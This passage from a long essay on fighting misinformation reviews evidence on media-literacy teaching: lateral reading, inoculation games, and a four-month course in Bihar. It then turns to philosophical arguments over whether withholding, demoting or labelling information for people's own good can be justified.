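A reader who suspects that the government controls a statistics office has good reason to discount news that favours the government, but not news that embarrasses it, because a controlled office would not have published that. The office can therefore earn trust by reporting embarrassing figures. By the same logic, a president who dismisses a chief statistician after a bad report makes later good reports less believable, even if nobody has altered them. But embarrassing figures do not reassure readers who think the staff are plotting against the government. Those readers will discount the bad news instead, so no single report will convince both groups.

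Governments sometimes take control of the institutions that supply information. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced officials at the national statistics institute, and for years the institute reported inflation of roughly 10% while private economists estimated about 25%. The government fined some of the economists who published their own estimates. But people who bought groceries every week could still see prices rising, and other researchers kept collecting prices independently.

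Inflation is unusually easy to check in this way. A false figure for unemployment or air pollution could last much longer, because few people can compare it with their own experience. Using a mixture of public and private sources, as Herzog prefers, is a sensible precaution, and so is publishing the data behind official figures so that outsiders can recalculate them. These safeguards require that outsiders be free to publish what they find, which is why the fines in Argentina were so damaging.

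## Teaching people to judge information

Outsiders can recalculate official figures when a statistics office publishes its data, but most citizens will never try. Defenders of the capacity view therefore also want schools to teach people how to judge what they read. In the headline experiments, Americans with more years of education were hardly better at telling true news from false, but most people's schooling included few or no lessons on misinformation. Researchers have tested such lessons separately, from tips that take a minute to read to a four-month course.

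### What the lessons teach

The cheapest method is to give people a short list of tips, such as distrusting sensational headlines and checking a site's web address carefully. Tips mainly remind readers to do what they already know how to do. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that a list based on Facebook's own advice helped Americans tell true headlines from false ones. It also helped well-educated Indians who were online, but not people in a largely rural part of northern India.

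Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what others say about its source. It gives a novice a practical way to apply Goldman's tests of expertise, because she doesn't have to rely on a website's own claims about its credentials and track record.

Psychological inoculation, or "prebunking", gives people practice with weakened examples of manipulation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, describes two steps, warning people that someone may try to mislead them and refuting the misinformation in advance. Some inoculations address a single claim. Before the next Han Kuang exercise, for example, a broadcaster could warn viewers that they will hear claims about a rehearsal for escape, and show them where the armoured vehicle goes. Others address techniques such as emotional manipulation,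 in the hope that people will recognise them in stories nobody has refuted yet.

A classroom course can combine all of these and repeat them over several weeks, and it gives students a teacher and classmates to argue with. Governments that promote "media literacy" usually mean a course like this.

### Looking up the source

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019) watched 45 people judge websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates. One task used the two groups of children's doctors that Levy discusses, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the much smaller American College of Pediatricians. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where a professional layout and scientific references impressed them. The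 fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to look up the organisation.

Pupils can learn lateral reading. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) had teachers in an American city give six 50-minute lessons on it in a compulsory course on government. The 271 pupils who took these lessons improved more at judging online sources than 228 pupils who took the ordinary course. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning classes at random, so differences between teachers may explain part of the gain.

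Folco Panizza and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 5,387 participants to different conditions in two online experiments. Some saw a pop-up that explained lateral reading. The pop-up made them more accurate when they did not already know the source. Paying people for correct answers helped more generally, which suggests that many people could judge better if they tried harder.

These results can be reconciled with Aslett's experiments, in which searching online made people believe more false news. Searching for the publisher is more promising than searching for a new story, because someone has usually written about a site that has printed hoaxes for years.

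Lateral reading helps less with stories that are true but misleading. A reader who looked up the *Chicago Tribune* after seeing its story about the vaccinated doctor would learn only that it is an established newspaper.

### The dispute over inoculation

The best-known inoculation is *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played. In the game, players spread misinformation and win followers by using six techniques, including impersonation, trolling and conspiracy theories. In early studies, people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing than before, and the game's designers took this as evidence that it works.

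*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) re-analysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. It measured players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones (sensitivity) separately from their general tendency to answer "true" or "false" (response bias). It found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, but were no better at telling true from false where the two sets of headlines were comparable.

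The original studies of the Bad News game tested mostly false posts, so it was easy to miss that the game also reduced belief in true ones. One study used eighteen false posts and only three true ones. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of Canadian undergraduates repeated that study with more true posts. Players' belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations, much as the designers would have predicted, but their belief in true posts also fell, by 0.51 standard deviations.

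One study seemed to be an exception, because sensitivity among its 1,002 Indian adults improved by 0.45 standard deviations after the game. But every participant saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested the same headlines on 150 Indians in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, and showed half of them the two sets in the opposite order. The chance that a participant would rate a random true headline above a random false one was 73% before the game and 72% afterwards. The sample was too small to detect a very slight improvement, but one as large as in the earlier study should have been visible.

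Defenders of inoculation have replied with a much larger analysis. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information, without making them more suspicious in general. Sander van der Linden, one of the co-authors, helped to create the game *Bad News*. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, is impressed by the team's methods but points out that all the data came from their own research group. If the group's experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are too obviously manipulative, combining more of them will not remove it.

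Another review, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combined 30 experiments with a total of 30,530 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more skeptical overall but no better at telling true information from false. Only paying people for correct answers improved this ability without changing how skeptical they were.

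Part of the disagreement may be about what people are learning to detect. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that 50-second videos made people better at telling manipulative posts from other posts, and at recognising particular techniques such as scapegoating. The 20-second versions also helped people recognise techniques, but mostly did not make them better at identifying manipulative posts. Recognising manipulation is useful, but it does not establish whether a post is true. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research in which reputable newspapers also produced highly polarised coverage, one of the warning signs that *Bad News* teaches. The skill therefore helps people find the truth only to the extent that false stories use these techniques more than true ones do. They may do so in an experiment's examples but not in what people read every day.

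Defenders have also begun to change the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, acknowledge that the games may affect how people judge real news and that the benefits fade without reminders. They added exercises that tell players which of their answers were right. The gains were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations in the experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list. According to Neuroscience News, reminders can make the effects of inoculation last longer, because people resist misinformation only as long as they remember the training. A single game is therefore unlikely to protect anyone for years.

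### Four months of lessons in Bihar

The largest test of a sustained course took place in Bihar, India's poorest state. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with a state agency called Jeevika. The agency offered pupils aged 13 to 18 a free course with a government certificate, and about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages signed up. The researchers then chose half of the villages at random for lessons on misinformation. Pupils in the other villages learned conversational English, so both groups spent time with a teacher and classmates and only the subject differed.

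The misinformation course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Pupils learned what misinformation is and what harm it does, how their own biases and those of the media work, and how to check a source before sharing a story. In the last session, which also covered vaccines, they acted out a family dinner at which a child tries to correct a parent. The course taught pupils to ask who is qualified to speak on a subject and suggested government health workers as a source on health, but it did not recommend particular newspapers or channels.

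Afterwards, the researchers asked pupils in both groups to judge eight health claims, of which half were true and only two had come up in the lessons. Many of the false claims were widely believed. In the villages without the course, for example, 55% of pupils believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. About four months later, the researchers telephoned some 2,000 of the pupils and a parent or guardian of each. The table gives the effects of the course in standard deviations.

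| What the researchers measured | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health claims from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political stories from false ones | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Choosing to share true claims rather than false ones | 0.21 | Not tested |
| Knowing which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Preferring scientific medicine | 0.21 | Not tested |
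| Taking action against misinformation | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Parents telling true health claims from false ones | Not tested | 0.27 |

Amar and colleagues estimate that the course moved the median pupil from the 50th percentile to the 61st. This estimate is an average over everyone in the chosen villages, but only about half of the pupils attended all four sessions, so the effect was probably larger for those who attended regularly.

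The most surprising result is that the course also helped pupils judge political stories. The lessons avoided politics because the researchers' partner was a government, and the stories spread during India's 2024 general election, after the lessons had ended. Pupils could not have been remembering the answers, so they seem to have learned something general from examples about health.

The course did less to make pupils act on what they had learned. Pupils could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and the course did not make them more likely to choose the newspaper. On average, it also did not make them more willing to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who dispel rumours in their community. Boys became more willing to do this but girls did not, although both had improved equally at judging claims. Amar and colleagues suggest that local expectations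 discourage girls from speaking up in public. Pupils of both sexes also remained reluctant to correct a friend. Better education may therefore not produce more counter-speech, because people who recognise a falsehood may still not challenge it.

Shorter lessons in similar places had produced no measurable effect. In 2021 Sumitra Badrinathan, one of the same researchers, reported that an hour of face-to-face training had no overall effect on people in Bihar. Other researchers had no success when they gave tips in person or adapted inoculation for people who were not online. Length and repetition may explain why the four-month course worked better, but it also had specially recruited teachers, a certificate and the government's endorsement, and the trial did not test these features separately. The English teachers came from a different pool, so better teaching may account for some of the gain.

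Higham's objection to the games could also apply to the Bihar study, which compared average ratings of true and false claims. Higham and colleagues have shown that this method can make a change in response bias look like an improvement in sensitivity. The pupils' gains came from rejecting false claims. Their belief in true claims fell slightly at first, but four months later the difference was too small to detect.

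The pupils probably became better judges of health claims, not just more suspicious of all of them. Amar and colleagues found that after four months, belief in false claims had dropped by more than 0.30 standard deviations and belief in true ones by at most 0.06. Suspicion alone is unlikely to explain that difference, even though nearly all pupils believed the true claims anyway. Suppose that 95% of pupils accept a true claim and 50% accept a false one. If they became just suspicious enough for the 50% to fall to 40%, the 95% would fall only to about 92%. But the study measured changes relative to how much answers usually vary, and answers vary very little when nearly everyone accepts a claim. The small drop for the true claim would therefore equal 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for the false one.

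### When it pays to be more suspicious

Amar and colleagues were not troubled by the pupils' slight initial doubt about true claims. The pupils had started out trusting nearly everything, in a country where prominent channels broadcast video game clips as combat footage during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Some extra suspicion may be sensible there, but the same lesson could do harm elsewhere.

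The trusting reader from the signal detection examples, who accepts 85% of true claims and 50% of false ones, shows why. Suppose a lesson makes her like the even-handed reader, who accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The lesson has only made her harder to convince, and her sensitivity is unchanged. The table shows how many of 1,000 claims she judges correctly.

| Setting | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
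|---|---|---|
| 5% of claims are false | 833 | 700 |
| Half of claims are false | 675 | 700 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this lesson helps her only where more than about 43% of claims are false. Estimates for news in the United States and Europe are closer to 5%. Schools in Finland and Bihar might therefore need different lessons, even if their pupils are equally good at telling true claims from false ones.

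The effect of a lesson also depends on who receives it. *From emergence to amplification* describes research in which media literacy tips, fact-checks and news reports about misinformation made people more suspicious of all information. In related studies, the harm could outweigh the benefit among people who had not already seen the misinformation. People who already distrust the media can also react badly. In an experiment described in The Jakarta Post's *Can prebunking outpace fake news* (2025), prebunking improved detection of false news overall, but sometimes made participants with a conspiratorial outlook more sceptical of true news.

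Warning people that some of what they read is false gives them a reason to doubt everything and no way to resolve the doubt. Lateral reading at least lets a pupil find out that a source is good. Seabrooke and colleagues make a similar criticism of *Bad News*, which gives players a lot of practice with falsehoods and very little with accurate news. An obvious improvement would be to use as many true examples as false ones, and to count dismissing a true report as a mistake.

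### Why years of schooling may not show

Six hours of lessons improved judgement in Bihar, yet Sultan and colleagues found no clear effect of education in the United States. This may be because education does not always teach the specific skills needed to check information. The historians in Wineburg's study had spent years learning to weigh documents, but that had not taught them to leave a web page and look up its owner.

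The two studies also made different comparisons. Sultan and colleagues held analytical thinking constant, which may have hidden part of the benefit of schooling, while the Bihar trial compared randomly assigned groups. The pupils in Bihar also had more to gain, because they already believed many false claims and only 19% of them used the internet. American pupils who have heard some of the advice before might improve less. Amar and colleagues see no reason why such a course would fail in richer countries with engaging schools and trusted institutions, but they have not tested it there.

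People most often cite Finland as a model. Its national curriculum, in force since 2016, makes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and evaluate many kinds of text, a goal of every subject. In 2020 Kari Kivinen, head of a Helsinki school, told the *Guardian* that pupils there learned in mathematics how statistics can mislead, in art how images can mislead, and in history how propaganda campaigns worked. Of these lessons, the one in mathematics would have helped readers of the *Tribune* story.

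Finland came first in every edition of the Media Literacy Index from 2017 to 2023, but this does not show that its media literacy teaching works. The index, published by the Open Society Institute in Sofia, combines measures including press freedom, school test results and trust, and does not test anyone's ability to judge information. Good public institutions partly create the conditions it measures, so a country could score well even if the teaching had little effect. And because the whole country follows the curriculum, researchers cannot compare Finnish pupils with a similar group who did not follow it. Carita Kiili and colleagues (2018) did test 426 Finnish sixth-graders, and found that they had more trouble questioning a commercial website than recognising a trustworthy academic one. Finland shows that a country can build media literacy into every subject, but this evidence does not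 establish how much the teaching achieves.

### Compulsory lessons and free judgement

Families in Bihar could turn the course down, but pupils cannot opt out of a national curriculum. A defender of self-reliance might object that such a curriculum lets the state shape the judgement it claims to respect.

Mill restricted his principle of liberty to people "in the maturity of their faculties", so he had no objection to compelling children, and he wanted the law to make parents educate them. But he did not want the state to control what all children learn. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He thought the state should instead test children through public examinations and leave most of the teaching to others. On religion, politics and other disputed subjects, examiners could ask who holds which opinions and on what grounds,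 but not which side is right.

Mill's rule works fairly well for lessons on misinformation. An examiner could ask a pupil to find out who pays for a website, or to explain why a politician's opponents doubt a statistic. A pupil should not lose marks for trusting the opposition's newspaper. The Bihar course partly followed the rule, since it taught general questions and endorsed no news outlet. However, it also promoted vaccination, and the researchers counted lower trust in practitioners of ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, as an improvement. Mill would probably have allowed examiners to test facts about vaccines, but the course still gave pupils some conclusions as well as the means of reaching their own.

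Philosophers who defend epistemic paternalism argue that schools already control information for pupils' own good, and that people accept it. Goldman notes that health classes don't give drug pushers equal time to argue that drugs are safe. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that a teacher might even be justified in saying that all drugs are bad, if a more accurate account would confuse pupils and lead them to worse conclusions.

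Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, thinks this misunderstands what good teachers do. They decide much of the syllabus in advance, but they also find out what interests their pupils, follow some questions further than planned and drop others that nobody takes up. Simpson compares them to a chess coach, who knows more than the trainee about openings and endgames. But the trainee often knows better whether she is ready to learn something new or should practise what she has already learned. A coach who consults her will probably teach her more than one who forces her through a fixed programme.

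This argument is about results as well as respect, since pupils tend to forget what doesn't interest them. Simpson also suspects that simplified drug education has left many people with false beliefs about the relative dangers of marijuana, alcohol and prescription painkillers. He admits that these are empirical questions and that he has not reviewed the data. The Bihar trial fits his account, because its teachers used discussion and role play in a region where pupils mostly learn by rote. However, nobody tested the same syllabus with lectures.

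Student-led teaching is still compulsory, but it requires pupils to learn how to look up a source rather than accept the school's judgement of it. A pupil can later use this method to check a newspaper her teacher favours, or decide not to use it at all. If the school only tells her which newspapers to avoid, she may never find out whether the advice was sound.

### When the government writes the syllabus

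The political scientist John Marshall told Stanford Social Innovation Review that in-school training has the greatest potential he has seen against misinformation. But he wonders how to persuade governments to introduce it when politicians spread or benefit from falsehoods. Amar and colleagues describe an Indian member of parliament who held an event promoting cow urine as a cure for Covid-19, after which several people went to hospital. A government with such members may not want pupils to practise on political examples.

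Even a cooperative government can narrow what a course covers. The researchers in Bihar had to leave out politics and were not allowed to ask families which party they supported. Pupils applied what they had learned to political stories anyway, so a government that teaches people to question health rumours may find it hard to stop them from questioning its own claims.

A government could also use lessons to promote its own version of events. Since September 2022, Russian schools have held weekly lessons called "Conversations about Important Things", some of which present the state's account of the war in Ukraine. A government that does this could easily call its critics' work misinformation and train pupils to recognise it. Some inoculation would suit this purpose well, since a warning about people who "discredit opponents" applies to honest critics as much as to liars. Lateral reading is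 harder to misuse, because pupils check what others say about a source, including an official one. But it protects them only if those others are free to publish.

### Adults who have left school

Marshall also worries about how to reach adults. Simpson remarks that many people who believe harmful falsehoods are not in a classroom seeking an expert's help. Mill's exemption for children does not cover adults, so the state can offer them lessons but not compel them to attend.

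Children can pass on some of what they learn to their parents. In Bihar, parents of pupils who had taken the course became better at judging health claims, perhaps because they saw the handouts or helped with homework. The researchers could not detect a reliable improvement on other subjects. They estimate that the course cost $4.84 per pupil, and that it would cost under $1 if ordinary teachers gave the lessons and the curriculum already existed. Teaching parents through their children does not reach adults who have no children at school.

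Some adults will choose to take a course. Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock (2022) studied older Americans who took a free online course that included lateral reading. They judged 64% of headlines correctly before the course and 85% afterwards, while a comparison group hardly improved. However, the participants had chosen to enrol, and they were already better at judging headlines than the comparison group before the course began.

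Simpson wants educators to find out what people who believe conspiracy theories are looking for, and to present reliable information in a way that "meets them half-way". He concedes that this may be wildly optimistic. The small minority who see most of the misinformation often seek it out, and they have little reason to take a course that teaches them to doubt it.

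## Controlling information for people's own good

People who would never take a course in checking sources might still believe fewer falsehoods if someone else removed them first. Epistemic paternalists think removing them can be justified even when nobody has asked for it. They usually begin with the practice of keeping certain evidence from juries, which few people object to.

### Why a jury may judge better with less evidence

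In his 1991 paper, Goldman considered a principle that seems hard to deny: someone who controls the evidence on a question another person must decide should share all of it, if sharing it takes almost no effort or expense. American judges routinely depart from it. They may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value. Prosecutors generally cannot use a defendant's past crimes to show that he is the sort of person who would commit another.

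Suppose the other evidence in a burglary trial makes the defendant 60% likely to be guilty. He also has an earlier conviction, and such records are one and a half times as common among guilty defendants as among innocent ones. A perfect reasoner would use the conviction to raise the figure to 69%. Jurors who treat such a record as six times as common among the guilty would reach 90%. If the judge withholds it, they stay at 60%, which is nine points too low instead of 21 points too high. But jurors who overreacted only slightly, and treated the record as twice as common, would reach 75%. Withholding the record would make their judgement worse, because 75% is closer to 69% than 60% is.

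The benefit therefore depends on how badly people misread a piece of evidence, which the controller has to know or guess. Goldman wanted controllers to be experts. He also distinguished control by the state from control by isolated individuals, and Aird quotes his warning that there are "historical reasons" for great caution about state control. Trials have safeguards that a news feed lacks, because lawyers for both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can challenge the decision on appeal.

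### Why people may turn down help

Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book takes the argument beyond the courtroom. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People's judgement is biased in ways that they cannot reliably correct by trying harder.
2. Outside aids, such as statistical formulas for making diagnoses, can improve it.
3. People overrate their own judgement, so they think that others need such aids more than they do.
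4. They will therefore often decline to use them.
5. So it is sometimes justified to impose an aid on people without asking them.

Good evidence supports the second and third premises. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared formulas with trained professionals at predicting people's health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the professionals did clearly better in only a few studies. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2021) found that three in four Americans overestimated their ability, relative to other people, to tell true headlines from false ones. On average, respondents ranked themselves 22 percentiles too high.

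The first premise is weaker, at least for news. Paying people for correct answers improved their judgement of headlines, so some could evidently do better by trying harder, though they are unlikely to be paid for reading their own feeds carefully. The third premise also applies to the people in charge. An official who decides what others may read will probably overrate her own judgement too, and her mistakes affect everyone. A defender could answer that strict rules should bind the official, as the rules of evidence bind a judge.

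Ahlstrom-Vij does not want unlimited control of information. In a passage Bullock quotes in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that removes all misleading information from public view. He thinks this might greatly improve what citizens know, but that there may be very strong reasons to hesitate before giving a government such power.

### Removing, demoting and labelling a post

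Suppose Facebook wants to stop people from believing that Taiwan's president is rehearsing his escape. It could remove a clip that makes the claim, show the clip to fewer people, or label it. It could take any of these measures with or without consulting its users, and either to improve their beliefs or merely to please advertisers. But the three measures differ in how far they interfere with inquiry.

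Removal clearly interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit. Aird argues that Ahlstrom-Vij's definition protects this freedom and makes no exception for false material. A researcher who wants to trace the rumour, for example, needs the clip even if it is false. Aird is answering a possible objection that stopping a lie takes nothing of value from anyone, just as silencing a man who is about to lie to a friend hardly seems to interfere with the friend.

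Demotion is harder to classify, because any feed has to put some posts above others and there is no neutral order to compare it with. If a user has asked to see the newest posts first and Facebook secretly moves the clip to the bottom, it is interfering with how she chose to look for information. If she has chosen a feed that favours reliable sources, Facebook is doing what she asked. Usually, Facebook chooses the order and does not say which posts it has demoted. Users can still find the clip by searching, but they will not search for it if they do not know it exists. Secret demotion to protect people's beliefs therefore seems to meet all three conditions, though it interferes less than removal.

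A label under the clip adds information and leaves the clip in place, so on most understandings of interference it does not interfere. Bullock and Simpson understand interference more broadly, to include pressing information on people who have not asked for it. One of Bullock's examples is a smoker who wants to live for the moment like a rock star and would prefer a cigarette packet without health warnings. On this broader understanding, even a small label interferes slightly. A notice that covers the clip until the user has read it interferes more, and comes closer to the paternalism that needs a defence.

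### Levy on nudges as evidence

Labels and rankings are examples of what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called "nudges" in 2008. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level will sell more fruit, and if an employer makes a higher pension contribution the default, most staff will keep it. Critics say that nudges work by bypassing people's reasoning, and so fail to respect their autonomy.

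Levy thinks the critics misunderstand how nudges work. He argues that most nudges are implicit recommendations, and that it is rational to take a recommendation into account. He discusses an experiment in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists. When asked whether to order a scan, 54% of the specialists ordered one, but when told that another doctor had already ordered it, 71% let it go ahead. The experimenters called this a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that a colleague's decision is evidence about a difficult case, and that the specialists were right to give it some weight.

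Levy applies the same idea to public debate. A broadcaster that gives one climate scientist and one sceptic equal time in effect tells viewers that experts are evenly divided. Correcting the balance gives viewers better evidence, and Levy thinks people who oppose such changes are unknowingly defending misleading testimony. He has also suggested that offering someone a platform is a way of vouching for them, which can be a reason not to offer one.

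Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, accepts that some nudges inform people. A calorie label, for example, gives them something to think about. But he argues that many nudges merely trigger a bias. An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) supports him. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. A number from a wheel of fortune is not a recommendation, so Levy's account does not explain this result. Grundmann adds that even a nudge like this could give someone knowledge, if the person behind it reliably steers people towards the truth. The person nudged would then know something without having a reason she could state, so she would hardly be governing her own beliefs.

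Hidden nudges are a further problem for Levy. He defends nudges partly because people weigh them like other advice, taking into account who gives it. We ignore a friend's praise for a restaurant if we know she owns it. A Facebook user who does not know that the company has demoted a post, or that a minister asked it to, cannot make that adjustment. Hidden demotion therefore lacks a feature that, on Levy's account, makes it reasonable to follow a nudge. He acknowledges that people may legitimately worry about who could be trusted to nudge them.

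A platform could meet much of this objection by marking the posts it has demoted, publishing its rules and letting users turn demotion off. The nudge could still work if users knew about it. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people that the default answer on a form about end-of-life care was meant to influence them, and the default still had much of its effect.

### What a hidden item would have revealed

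Joshi argued in 2025 that hiding one piece of evidence can leave people worse informed about something else, because they would have combined it with other things they know. He calls this an "epistemic spillover". Whoever hides the evidence usually cannot predict the spillover, since only the people affected know what else they know.

Suppose Facebook removes a genuine video of the president's convoy during a drill because many viewers take it as proof that he is fleeing. One woman who would have seen it lives near the route. That morning a closed road delayed the ambulance taking her father to hospital, and nobody has told her why the road was closed. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the drill was responsible, since roadworks and burst pipes are more common causes. The video shows the convoy turning into her road at the time of the delay, and such footage is 20 times as likely to exist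 if the drill closed the road as if something else did. Seeing it would raise her estimate to 83%, and she could ask the defence ministry to keep a lane open next year. By removing the video to protect other viewers from a false belief about the president, Facebook has kept her from learning what probably delayed the ambulance.

Joshi thinks such losses will usually outweigh any lucky gains, because people are fairly good at seeing what most evidence supports. Expertise does not remove the problem. A climate scientist may know that a finding will mislead the public about warming, but the finding may also bear on the cost of a policy, which is a question for economists. If she judges its importance to that question too, she is working outside her field.

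A paternalist can reply that falsehoods also affect other beliefs. Someone who thinks the president has fled may also disbelieve a genuine air-raid warning issued in his name. The loss from removing an item also depends on what it is. An invented story about an airport contains little real evidence, so hiding it deprives people of little except the knowledge that somebody is spreading it. Hiding the convoy video takes away more, because it is genuine and people can combine it with other facts. Joshi's objection is therefore strongest against removing true but misleading items, which may also do the most harm. For these, placing an explanation beside the item has a clear advantage, because viewers can learn where the convoy went and the woman keeps her evidence.

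### What people want to learn

Simpson's objection concerns people's interests. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both hold that a true belief benefits someone only if it bears on a question that interests them. Simpson mentions that 60,817 people attended an Australian football match in 1998, which gives most readers a true belief but doesn't benefit them, because the question doesn't interest them.

Anyone who controls information to help people has to know what they want to find out, and this changes as they go along. In one of Simpson's examples, a well-read man in a library overhears a woman say she is looking for books on the Vietnam War, and he hides the least reliable one in his bag before she reaches the shelf. But she may later become interested in war photography, or in the battles her father fought in, and the hidden book may be a good place to start on one of those subjects. He could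 have asked her what she wanted to know, but then he would have been helping her with her inquiry and would no longer have been a paternalist.

A defender might say that everyone ought to take an interest in some subjects, such as a dangerous new virus. Simpson accepts this but asks how much of a person's limited time such a subject deserves. Even a conscientious person has other things to learn. Sometimes she would gain more by thinking over what she already knows than by reading anything new, and she is usually the best judge of how to divide her time.

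Recording every click doesn't necessarily tell platforms what their users' interests are, though they might claim it does. Simpson allows that a helper can sometimes discover a person's interests without asking, but clicks mostly show what holds someone's attention, and a person can watch ten videos about a conspiracy theory because she wants to refute it. A more convincing reply to Simpson is that people's interests hardly differ on some questions. Anyone who looks up the date of an election wants the correct date, and a page with the wrong one will rarely help them learn anything else. Simpson's objection is therefore stronger against broad programmes of control than against removing a few plain errors that would defeat almost any reader's purpose.

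### Why better beliefs would justify interference

Even if controlling information did improve people's beliefs, it would need a justification, and Bullock argues that epistemic paternalists face a dilemma in giving one. They can say either that better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, or that better beliefs are valuable in themselves.

If the aim of epistemic paternalism is to improve people's lives, it is a form of ordinary paternalism, like rules about seat belts. It then loses its special connection with truth, because false beliefs sometimes improve people's lives too. A patient may feel less pain after taking a sugar pill that she believes is a drug, and exaggerated warnings about marijuana might keep some teenagers away from it. A government that controlled information to improve welfare would have a reason to spread such falsehoods whenever they worked.

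If better beliefs are valuable in themselves, the paternalist has to explain why that value outweighs a person's right to run her own life. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to someone who is asleep. The sleeper learns quantum mechanics but has no interest in it or use for it. Most people would say she has a legitimate complaint, even though she gained knowledge.

Ahlstrom-Vij tries to avoid such cases by requiring that there be no other kind of reason against the interference. Bullock answers that there always is one, since interfering with competent adults overrides their authority over their own affairs. She would instead weigh the reasons against each other, and accepts that interference can sometimes be justified. In one of her cases, a doctor knows from a test that a pregnant woman's child will not have a fatal inherited disease. The woman has chosen not to learn the result,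 and is worrying needlessly. Bullock thinks telling her would probably do more good than harm.

The paternalist could accept that welfare is what matters and add a separate rule against deceiving people. Bullock would call this rule arbitrary if it rested only on the value of true belief, but it could rest on trust, since nobody would believe a health ministry known to lie whenever lying helped. Another way to avoid the dilemma is to restrict information in order to protect other people. Much of the concern about vaccine rumours is for those whom an unvaccinated person might infect, and a policy meant to protect them is not paternalistic. It would still conflict with Scanlon's original principle, which does not let a state restrict speech because of what listeners might do once persuaded. It would also justify much less control, because many false beliefs endanger only the people who hold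 them.

### Aird's puzzle

Aird assumes for the sake of argument that epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified, and asks who could carry it out on a large scale. His puzzle concerns misinformation about Covid-19, but he thinks that it applies more widely:

1. There is some reason to remove misinformation and ban those who spread it, because this would work.
2. Whoever does so should be well placed to serve, reliably, the epistemic interests of the people affected.
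3. Only governments and large companies have enough power to do it.
4. Neither governments nor large companies are well placed in that way.
5. So nobody can put such policies into practice.
6. So nobody can effectively combat the misinformation.

To support the first premise, Aird cites research in which bans reduced the audiences of prominent conspiracy theorists. This gives some reason to consider such policies, although a smaller audience is not quite the same as fewer false beliefs. The second premise is modest. Aird compares it to requiring that rubbish collectors have the equipment and ability to collect rubbish.

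He calls the third premise trivially true because a lone individual plainly lacks the power. But many groups are larger than one person and smaller than a government. A doctors' association, for example, could publish a list of unreliable health sites, and millions of people could set their browsers to block them. This would not be paternalism, however, because people would have chosen the filter themselves. The premise is roughly right for control that people have not chosen.

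The fourth premise is the crux, and Aird's evidence for it is uneven. He cites a whistleblower's report that Facebook knew its software was pushing users towards extreme material and failed to act, and he argues that companies will put their duty to shareholders before users' interests whenever the two conflict. Both points are relevant. He also cites the finding that false stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be reposted on Twitter, but this is evidence more about Twitter's users than about its managers. For governments, the evidence used to justify the Iraq war is a fair example. His other British example, the bus with a false figure for the cost of European Union membership, came from a referendum campaign that opposed the government's official position.

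Aird suggests that the puzzle may be unavoidable. Conspiracy theories flourish where institutions are untrustworthy, but it is unsafe to let those institutions suppress them. If institutions are trustworthy, there will be fewer such theories and less need for suppression. This argument holds only if domestic distrust is the main source of misinformation. State media in China did much to spread the rumour about Taiwan's president, and would have a motive to do so however honest Taiwan's own institutions were.

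The final step does not follow either, since counter-speech or teaching might succeed where suppression is unavailable. Aird thinks that individual efforts have already failed, but he does not consider what well-funded schools or public media could do. Another reply is that large platforms control information whatever anyone decides. If Facebook stops demoting falsehoods, its software will still rank posts by some other standard, such as how long they keep people watching. An untrustworthy company may be better with published rules about falsehood than without them.

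That reply is weaker when a state is given new powers. Aird imagines a government that gains the power to censor in a pandemic, uses it well, and later turns it against journalists who expose corruption. The later censorship isn't paternalistic, because it no longer aims to help the public, but the government would not have the power if paternalists had not asked for it. Simpson also warns in a footnote that people with bad intentions will seek control of any such apparatus once it exists.

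### Courts and independent bodies

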